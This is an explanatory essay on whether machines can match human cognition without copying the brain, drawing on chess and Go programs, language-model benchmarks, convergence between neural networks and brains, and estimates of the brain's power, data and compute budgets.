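The human figure is the rate for Gobet's masters and counts only positions they mentioned aloud, so the true figure may be higher. AlphaZero examines nearly 900 times fewer positions than Stockfish, but about a million times more than a master. Silver and colleagues call its selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". Any resemblance to human search came from training, since nobody had given the program a list of a master's chunks.

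The same algorithm learned Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, and shogi, or Japanese chess. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games. In 2023, however, an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program of the same general type. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. Strong human players would have seen the danger. By the strict standard, under which a machine must succeed on anything a tester might try, KataGo did not match people, although it would beat almost any of them in an ordinary game.

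### Why language models predict the next word

Engineers used next-word prediction in speech recognition long before they used it in chatbots. When two phrases sound alike, such as "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", a recogniser is more accurate if it also takes into account which phrase is more likely.

Predicting the next word also suits neural networks because ordinary text supplies both the input and the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. A sentence of 20 words provides 19 training examples. The usual measure of error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If p is ¼, the error is 2, and if training raises p to ½, the error falls to 1.

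*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the usual design for these models. Earlier networks for language mostly read one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. This wasted the capacity of graphics chips, which do thousands of multiplications at once. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage together.

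To do this, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to score how relevant the second word is to the first. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "The cat slept because it was tired", suppose the scores for "it" are 2 with "cat" and 0 with "slept". If these were the only two words, the shares would be e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, for "cat" and 0.12 for "slept". What the network passes on about "it" would then come mostly from "cat".

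The Google researchers justified this design by its translation scores and short training time. Their larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. They did not claim that the brain works this way, and it would be surprising if it did, because comparing every word with every earlier one in a 1,000-word passage takes about 500,000 comparisons, whereas Chase and Simon's master could hold about five chunks in mind. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that prediction error fell smoothly as they added computation, text and weights, which gave companies a reason to build much larger models.

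Neural networks were loosely inspired by the brain, so the builders of language models owed something to neuroscience. But they built these models without an account of how the brain produces or understands a sentence.

### Mathematics and code

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The corrected version of the test, which is run by the research group Epoch AI, has 43 problems, so the score leaves about one unsolved. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month that the best score had been about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025.

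Tier 4 has no human pass mark. Specialists write the problems in their own fields, and a mathematician who could solve one in number theory might be unable to solve one in geometry. Astra would therefore probably outscore any individual mathematician on the whole set, though this is an inference, not a contest result. OpenAI also claims successes outside such tests. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether one can always choose loops in a network that together cover every link exactly twice.

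OpenAI's description of Astra as the state of the art in software engineering compares it with other models, not with programmers. Programming contests allow a more direct comparison. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, university teams had five hours to write programs that passed hidden tests. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems under the same time limit, while the best human team solved 11. Contest problems are short and have an exact standard of success, unlike much of a programmer's work.

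### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test the ability to learn rather than stored skill. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the harder second one in July 2026.

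The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. A machine's score on a level is (h/a)², capped at 1, where a is the number of actions it takes and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. A machine that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. People had solved all 135 games, but no leading model scored even 1% when the test appeared in March 2026.

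Scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores for Astra in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

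| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | not applicable |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not applicable |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI itself measured the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out how much the memory features matter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models used different harnesses.

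The software around a model can also contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a known game with a handwritten harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet's rule is that testers should exclude software made for the benchmark but may allow general settings that any customer can use. By that rule, the 99.9% is legitimate. It also seems fairer for comparing the model with people, who remember what they were just thinking without writing it down. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies.

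ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. If the median had included people who gave up, Astra would have looked better. On these games, then, a machine has matched people in score and in how much experience of a new game it needs.

It is unclear how far this extends to other puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and may have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. More recently, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), on the news site Paktechstan, reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%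 on ARC-AGI-3, again only with the special set-up. Ning's results do not cover Astra, but the same question arises for any model built after the test came out.

### What machines have not matched

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes in its September 2026 analysis that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and it is still looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. Research is open-ended because a scientist has to choose a question worth asking and notice when it was the wrong one, often with no way to check the answer for years. Astra's scores on mathematics problems posed by other people are not evidence that it can do this reliably. A single solved conjecture is not evidence either, because it doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

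Learning on the job is another gap. A new employee who works out how the office accounts fit together still knows it a month later. A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so whatever it learns about a particular office has to be stored in notes or other saved text. Its performance then depends heavily on how that storage works. Astra scored 37 points lower when it could keep only its own notes, even within a single game. Better software may well close much of this gap, as it did for the puzzles, but an employee keeps learning over a career, which is far longer than a game.

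Machines have matched people at learning some new tasks from little data, but not at becoming competent from a human-sized amount of experience overall. Astra needed less experience of each new game than most people, but it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. AlphaZero started with only the rules and trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or nearly 2.9 billion positions, vastly more than any human master has seen.

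### Sutton's bitter lesson

The record of chess and Go is also the main evidence for the claim that studying minds is a distraction. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers plan as if the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. Suppose the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, and a researcher adds knowledge that helps a program as much as tripling its computing power. Researchers who added no knowledge would catch up in a little over three years just by buying new machines.

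His examples come from four fields. In chess, methods based on how people understand the game lost to deep search. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play made earlier efforts to encode human knowledge of Go irrelevant. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers first used methods that detected edges or simple solid shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learned which features to detect.

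Each time, according to Sutton, building knowledge into a system helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

Sutton accepts that researchers can in principle combine human knowledge with more computation. In practice, he says, the two compete for researchers' time, and built-in knowledge tends to make programs too complicated to benefit fully from faster machines. AlphaZero is good evidence for his view, since it replaced Stockfish's hand-designed formula and played better. Deep Blue is weaker evidence because its engineers had built a lot of knowledge from chess books into its chips. Its win shows that search combined with this knowledge could beat a champion, but it doesn't show that the knowledge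 was useless.

General methods also contain design choices. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution, which means applying the same small set of weights at every place in an image. Connecting each pixel of a 100-by-100 image to each of 10,000 units takes 100 million weights, while a convolution over three-by-three patches needs only nine. Convolution works because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. It is a powerful inductive bias with roots in research on the visual cortex. Silver and colleagues explain that Go suits such a network because the rules are the same all over the board, whereas in chess a pawn may move two squares only from its starting row.

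Sutton could answer that convolution is a broad assumption about images rather than a theory of how people recognise a chair, and that AlphaZero did well at chess even though its network suited chess less than Go. That is a fair defence of his lesson, but builders still need good general assumptions, and brains are one place to look for them.

The economist Brad DeLong asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) for what range of problems Sutton's lesson holds. Board games are an especially favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. If every trial takes a year, as when a school tries a new way to teach reading, faster chips do not produce more trials, so built-in knowledge might remain valuable for much longer.

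Sutton is more critical of language models than many readers of his essay expect. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He thinks they learn to imitate what people say but have no goal in the world by which to judge whether their output is right, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

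Astra's results a year later do not settle whether he was right about language models. Astra did very well in unfamiliar games, which seems to count against the idea that language models only imitate. But OpenAI credits reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) as well as training on text, so Astra may partly be the kind of system he hoped for.

### Learning from what people wrote

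Sutton's remark about human knowledge also suggests an objection to the empirical premise. Language models learn from text that human brains produced, so their builders may have only copied the brain's results without finding another way to do what it does.

The builders relied on human brains to produce the training text, but they did not have to understand how brains work. Text is evidence of what people do, just as the record of a chess game is evidence of what two players did, but it does not contain the brain's wiring or learning rules. If Block's Martians, whose minds work on different principles from ours, had written exactly the same books and web pages, training on that text would produce the same model, because the computer receives only the words.

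Text contains some information about human procedures, since people write out proofs, explain recipes and show their working. A model might learn a person's method from such passages, but it need not. Anthropic's researchers found that their model added 36 and 59 using a method that schools don't teach.

The objection does show that language models are not an independent route to human abilities. They needed people who already had those abilities and had written down an enormous amount of what they knew. Jones, the chess player who copied one grandmaster's moves against another, depended on grandmasters in a similar way, although he needed them during the game and a language model needs the writers only during training. The success of these models is therefore poor evidence that engineers could have built a machine to do the same things without human examples to learn from. The models' dependence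 on writing is also a reason to expect imitation alone to work less well for skills that people rarely put into words.

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so the objection about copying people does not apply to it. During training it discovered all 12 of the most common human openings on its own. But its builders could give it complete rules and an exact definition of winning. Mathematics and programming have partial substitutes, since a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, and a model can learn from the results without copying anyone. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a letter of condolence is kind or a historical judgement is fair, so builders still depend heavily on human examples and opinions for such tasks.

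## Whether hard tasks force brain-like solutions

Nobody designed AlphaZero or the language models from a theory of the brain, but training might have led them to the brain's methods anyway. The argument that any method will do assumes that many different mechanisms can produce the same successes. The most serious objection is that although there may be many ways to sort a list, workable solutions become scarcer as tasks get harder. The hardest tasks may have only one kind of solution, which evolution has already found, in which case any machine that succeeded at them would have to resemble a brain.

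### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins (2021) named this idea the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The systems that can do A are then a subset of those that can do B, so the harder task has the same number of solutions or fewer.

Their example compares telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background with sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. A network could tell a circle from a square by detecting corners, measuring area or, if the shapes never moved, checking a single pixel. None of these tricks would reliably identify dogs in photographs that vary in angle, distance and light.

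Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology. It does not follow that the remaining solutions are alike, because even two solutions can be very different. Bubble sort and merge sort both work on lists of any length, and longer lists do not make them more similar. A time limit would rule out bubble sort but still leave several fast methods that work differently from one another. In the early days, very few chess programs could beat a world champion, yet Deep Blue and AlphaZero have little in common beyond looking ahead at possible moves.

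For this reason, Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic rather than a law. They expect successful systems to share only the features that matter for the task, much as fins evolved separately in several groups of animals that swim. They also accept that some features of the brain may be historical accidents that evolution kept even though other solutions would have worked.

### A mathematical version

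In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to prove that the remaining solutions are alike. They distinguish two degrees of similarity between layers of two networks. Layers are weakly aligned if a weighted sum of the units in one, plus a constant, reproduces each unit in the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one for one, apart from differences of scale.

Their central idea is that the fixed function f inside each unit can turn weak alignment into strong alignment. Suppose f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Before f is applied, one network holds x and y, while another holds x + y and x − y. These pairs are weakly aligned, since adding and subtracting converts one into the other. After f is applied, the outputs are as follows:

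| x and y | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the first network, the last row is the sum of the two rows above it. Weighted sums preserve this relationship, so they would give 0, 2 in the last row of the second network. The true output is 2, 0, so the networks are no longer weakly aligned. Two networks that stay weakly aligned before and after f must have units that match individually, provided f does something useful in those units.

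Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer that a network needs to solve it. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must match. For example, if a task requires 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% must match. They also prove that if two minimal networks, meaning networks with no redundant units, are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers too, except in vanishingly rare cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

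Nobody has shown that brains or large language models are minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave this to future work. The theorem also assumes that the two networks are aligned at the final layer. This is a stronger condition than equal scores, since two systems can each label 90% of photographs correctly and get different ones wrong. The proofs are about layered networks with similar units, so they do not apply to a machine like Deep Blue.

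Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who trained networks on the same task from different random starting weights. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar, even though their weights became more different.

### Do different models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes more broadly that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on the same representation, because all of them are learning the statistics of the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to photographs and sentences.

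A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are neighbours. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculate the share that the networks have in common. If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

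They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten items out of 1,000 would score about 0.01, but most neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

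Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that after the scores are calibrated, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but the growth largely disappears on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. Larger models may therefore become more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how they arrange inputs overall.

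Some of the similarity may also be unrelated to the task. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Their average similarity on CKA was 0.864 with random weights, before any training, and 0.612 after training. Their shared design had made them alike, and training made them less so, whereas one would expect training to make them more alike if the task were forcing them together. CKA is an imperfect measure of this because redundant units can distort it, as Yamins and Nayebi point out.

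Huh and colleagues mention two other causes of similarity: researchers often want machines to think like people, and all favour designs that suit the available hardware. They also restrict their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A system built for one purpose may use shortcuts unrelated to a general picture of the world. So even if their hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that a chess program must resemble a chess player.

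### How researchers score a network against a brain

None of these comparisons between models involves a brain. To compare a network with a brain, researchers usually follow a procedure like this one:

1. Show an animal or a person a set of images and record the response of each neuron or, in a brain scanner, of each small patch of tissue.
2. Show the network the same images and record the outputs of all the units in one layer.
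3. Use most of the images to find weights for each neuron, so that a weighted sum of the units' outputs comes as close as possible to the neuron's responses.
4. Use these weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
5. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation anyone could achieve, given that a neuron never responds twice in exactly the same way.
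6. Repeat this for every layer and keep the best result.

If the correlation is 0.56 and the noise ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.7. Squaring the score gives the share of the predictable variation in the neuron's responses that the network explains, here 49%. For language, sentences take the place of images.

A high score shows that the network's units contain much of the information that the neurons carry, in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. This is an achievement because a neuron's response can depend on an image in very complicated ways. Yamins and Nayebi point out that early layers usually predict early visual areas best and later layers predict later ones. This order would not appear if the scores were high only because a network with thousands of units always contains some combination that works.

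A network's score for predicting neurons does not show that it works the same way as the brain. The score depends partly on the weights fitted to map the network's activity to the neurons' responses, and even untrained networks often predict neurons better than chance. In Marr's terms, two systems can also share a representation but use different algorithms. For example, two cash registers can both use Arabic numerals but add them differently.

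Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements accurately from a false theory. They also describe a recent experiment in which networks learned to predict simulated orbits very well but failed at related physics problems. The networks had apparently not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all their training data.

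### Monkeys' vision and human language

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from object recognition. In 2014, Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared artificial neural networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region late in the visual pathway that helps to identify objects. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best one explained about half of the predictable variation. The researchers had trained it to recognise objects, without using the neural recordings. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this network predicted the responses better than a network trained directly on neural responses.

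Networks trained on photographs also develop units in their early layers that respond to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the first visual area of the cortex. The networks learn these edge detectors during training. But their builders chose a convolutional design, which borrowed from research on the visual cortex, so some of the resemblance may come from the design rather than the task.

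Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern for language in 2021. They tested 43 language models on recordings from the human language network, the brain areas that respond strongly to language but little to other kinds of thinking. Models that predicted the next word more accurately also predicted these responses more accurately, and the best explained nearly all of the predictable variation in responses to sentences.

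That figure is probably too high. Earlier researchers had chosen the held-out items at random, so many came from the same passages as the items used for fitting. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to be similar regardless of content. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the same data in 2024 and found that, with random held-out items, a feature containing only timing information predicted the recordings better than a language model did.

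### When better models predict the brain worse

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the networks most accurate at recognising objects are not the best models of the visual cortex, though they should be if recognising objects forces networks to become brain-like. The study tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. As networks improved on ImageNet, their predictions of the neurons' responses tended to get worse. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the responses as well as one with 84.9% accuracy.

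The monkeys had seen only 28 images between them, although the experimenters moved each image around to find which parts excited the neurons. Such a small set would be weak evidence on its own, but Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three other sets of recordings. In their maps, the neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually go with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background, which may explain the trend.

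In a 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues found that networks became better models of the inferotemporal cortex as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then became worse as it rose further. At the peak, they explained about half of the variation between responses. The researchers also tested several hundred networks on a version of ImageNet for which they had human scores, and found that 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

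Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The network closest to people captured about half of the variation in these markings, and more accurate networks were much less similar to people. Some relied on background textures or writing in the picture.

Defenders of contravariance could reply that the networks and the monkeys have different tasks. A monkey does not need to sort photographs from the internet into a thousand categories, and Cao and Yamins expect different tasks to produce different solutions. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the objection to "any method". Labelling these photographs is hard, and more than a hundred networks have matched the human score while becoming less like the visual cortex. If the principle applies only when a machine's task is exactly the one that shaped the brain, it does not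 apply to most tasks on which we compare machines with people.

The evidence for language is similar but needs a different interpretation. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tracked language models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models' ability to predict activity in the human language network grew along with their knowledge of grammar. It was less closely linked to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. Once the models had passed human proficiency in language, better next-word prediction was no longer accompanied by better prediction of brain activity.

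Larger models did not reliably match brain data better either, once the researchers gave each model the same number of features for fitting. This counts against one of the predictions that the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives from the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

In people, reasoning and knowledge of the world depend largely on areas outside the language network, so a model that acquires these abilities might be becoming less like the language network and more like the rest of the brain. These results show that a model's resemblance to the language network is a poor guide to its further progress, but they do not show that the models reason differently from people.

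### What biological limits add

A task may also allow several solutions until another constraint rules most of them out. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple facts about brains rule out many of these solutions: a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and both firing and strong connections use energy.

For example, suppose two neurons have to represent how far east and how far north a rat is in a square box, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One neuron could represent east and the other north. Or each could represent a mixture of the two, with one firing most when the rat was in the north-east corner and the other when it was in the south-east. If neurons could fire at negative rates, the two codes would use the same energy, and neither would have an advantage.

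But the neurons must raise their activity so that it never falls below zero. When each neuron represents one direction, adding 1 is enough. A mixture with the same average spread reaches as low as −√2, so it needs about 1.41 added instead. If energy use is proportional to the square of the firing rate and the rat visits every part of the box equally, the average energy use per neuron is 4/3 for the separate code and 7/3 for the mixed one, which is 75% more. This may help explain why researchers often find neurons that respond to one recognisable thing.

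Energy use can also affect which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell describe a task in which the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on, while a third input also reveals the answer. A network learns to read the third input directly when it is strong, and to combine the other two when it is weak. They calculate that differences in energy use are enough to produce this switch.

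If Whittington and Dorrell are right, engineers would need to know very little about the brain to get brain-like solutions. They guess that ion channels, the timing of individual spikes, the branches of neurons and many other details rarely affect the algorithm. Engineers have already adopted versions of the two important constraints for their own reasons. The function that turns negative numbers into zero is standard in neural networks, and AlphaZero's training penalized large weights.

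Whittington and Dorrell say their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from brain areas involved in navigation, memory and planning, and they admit that vision needs much more work. Serre and Pavlick also give a reason to doubt that larger networks will develop the brain's mechanisms. Engineers increase a network's capacity by adding data and computation, whereas brains acquired theirs through a particular history of evolution and development. A few general constraints may not reproduce the results of that history.

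### What convergence would mean for builders

Even if hard tasks force brain-like solutions, builders can find them by training a network, without studying the brain. For example, the network in the 2014 object recognition experiment came to resemble the visual cortex without learning from any brain recordings. If hard tasks do not force such solutions, a machine can match people by some other method, as the most accurate image models seem to do.

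The objection could still show that understanding the brain is necessary if workable solutions were so rare that training would never find them. But the obstacle would then be the difficulty of the search, which we can't judge from the resemblance between successful systems. Cao and Yamins observe that researchers tried many approaches to object recognition that failed before they found one that worked. Even so, a network's training did most of the searching.

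The difficulty of the search better supports the weaker claim that understanding the brain is helpful. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo argued this in a 2018 opinion piece from the MIT School of Science, *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*. He compared engineers to people looking for a needle in a haystack, because so many algorithms might explain an ability, and said they can use measurements of the brain to decide where to look. If the contravariance principle is true, his advice is especially valuable for hard tasks on which machines have not yet matched humans, because the brain contains one of the few solutions. If many solutions work, engineers have a better chance of finding one on their own, and measurements of the brain would save them less time.

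## What the brain proves by existing

DiCarlo wants engineers to measure the brain and use the results. Engineers can learn something from the brain even before anyone measures it, because its existence shows that a physical object can do what people do by thinking. This makes the brain an existence proof, an actual instance that shows something is possible without showing how to make it.

Mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding it. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 days, but this does not tell us which two. The argument from the brain's existence is similar:

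1. Human brains perform every cognitive task that people perform.
2. A brain is a physical system and obeys the same laws as everything else.
3. Whatever a physical system actually does is physically possible.
4. So a physical system that performs these tasks is possible, using no more of any resource than brains use.

The conclusion is about physical systems in general, so applying it to computers requires a further premise. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task the brain can. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects this assumption. He accepts that the brain is physical, but argues that mathematical understanding relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Few computer scientists agree, and his view has become harder to defend now that computers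 solve research-level problems in mathematics, his main example.

The brain's existence does not show that people can find a working design, that they will find one by a particular date, or that their present methods lead to one. The sun, for comparison, shows that nuclear fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years. Physicists have understood this since the 1930s, yet no fusion plant supplies a public grid. The sun also holds its fuel together with the gravity of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of matter, so it does not show that a building-sized reactor is possible. The brain does set upper bounds on the resources a working design needs, and we can estimate several of them.

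### Power

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 20 watts must be enough for everything a person does by thinking. Today's models use far more electricity because of how engineers build them, not because physics requires it. But brains are made of living cells, so they do not show that silicon chips could do the same work on as little power.

Power also limits how much computing a brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. That is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one arithmetic operation for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ operations per second would be enough to match it. Carlsmith does not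 consider this kind of reasoning conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

### Words

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American families throughout the day and counted an average of about 12,300 adult words a day near a young child. At that rate, a person hears about 4.5 million words a year and 90 million by the age of 20. Reading for an hour a day would roughly double the total. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is nearly 12 trillion words, about 130,000 times as many as the person heard.

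*Better Wings*, an essay by the investment firm GV, claims that the AI industry trains models on more data than a human perceives in a lifetime. That is true of words but probably false if the data includes what people see. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10¹⁵ bytes to the brain, assuming 2 million nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second for 16,000 waking hours. He said this was about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models. But much of the visual data is repetitive, because the view usually changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak well, so sight can't be essential to learning language from so few words. Hearing, touch and the chance to ask questions may still help a great deal.

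### Genes

A newborn's brain already has some structure, so some of what looks like fast learning may be inherited. The human genome limits how much information a child can inherit through DNA. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities and therefore 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is about a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model's weights.

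The genome's 750 megabytes are far too little to list the brain's connections. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes about 36 bits, and a list of 100 trillion connections would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 600,000 times the size of the genome. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. Genes must instead supply general rules for how a brain grows and learns. These rules must fit in much less than 750 megabytes, because genes also have to build the rest of the body and much human DNA probably does nothing. But the genome needs a living cell to read it, much as a short computer program may depend on a large operating system.

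A short set of rules can still be very hard to find. There are about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible sequences as long as the human genome. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Evolution cannot have tried every sequence, so it must have improved designs that already worked.

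### Computation

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, which are steps such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a limited number of digits. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts about how many of these operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. The method he trusts most adds up the operations needed to model the activity of the brain's parts. Signals cross the connections between neurons roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

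He gives less weight to a method that takes the computing power machines use to approximate one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the figures assume enough memory to keep the processors busy and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

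A single Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a lack of computing speed no longer prevents engineers from building a machine that thinks like a person.

Learning takes much more computation than using what one has learned. In Carlsmith's example, a network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a photograph took about 10¹⁹ to train. To compare a brain with a model's training, we can count all the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is about 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

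| Brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years | GPT-4's training, as a multiple of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 10²² | 2,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 10²⁴ | 20 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his main range) | 10²⁶ | 0.2 |
| 10²¹ (he thinks a higher requirement unlikely) | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 |

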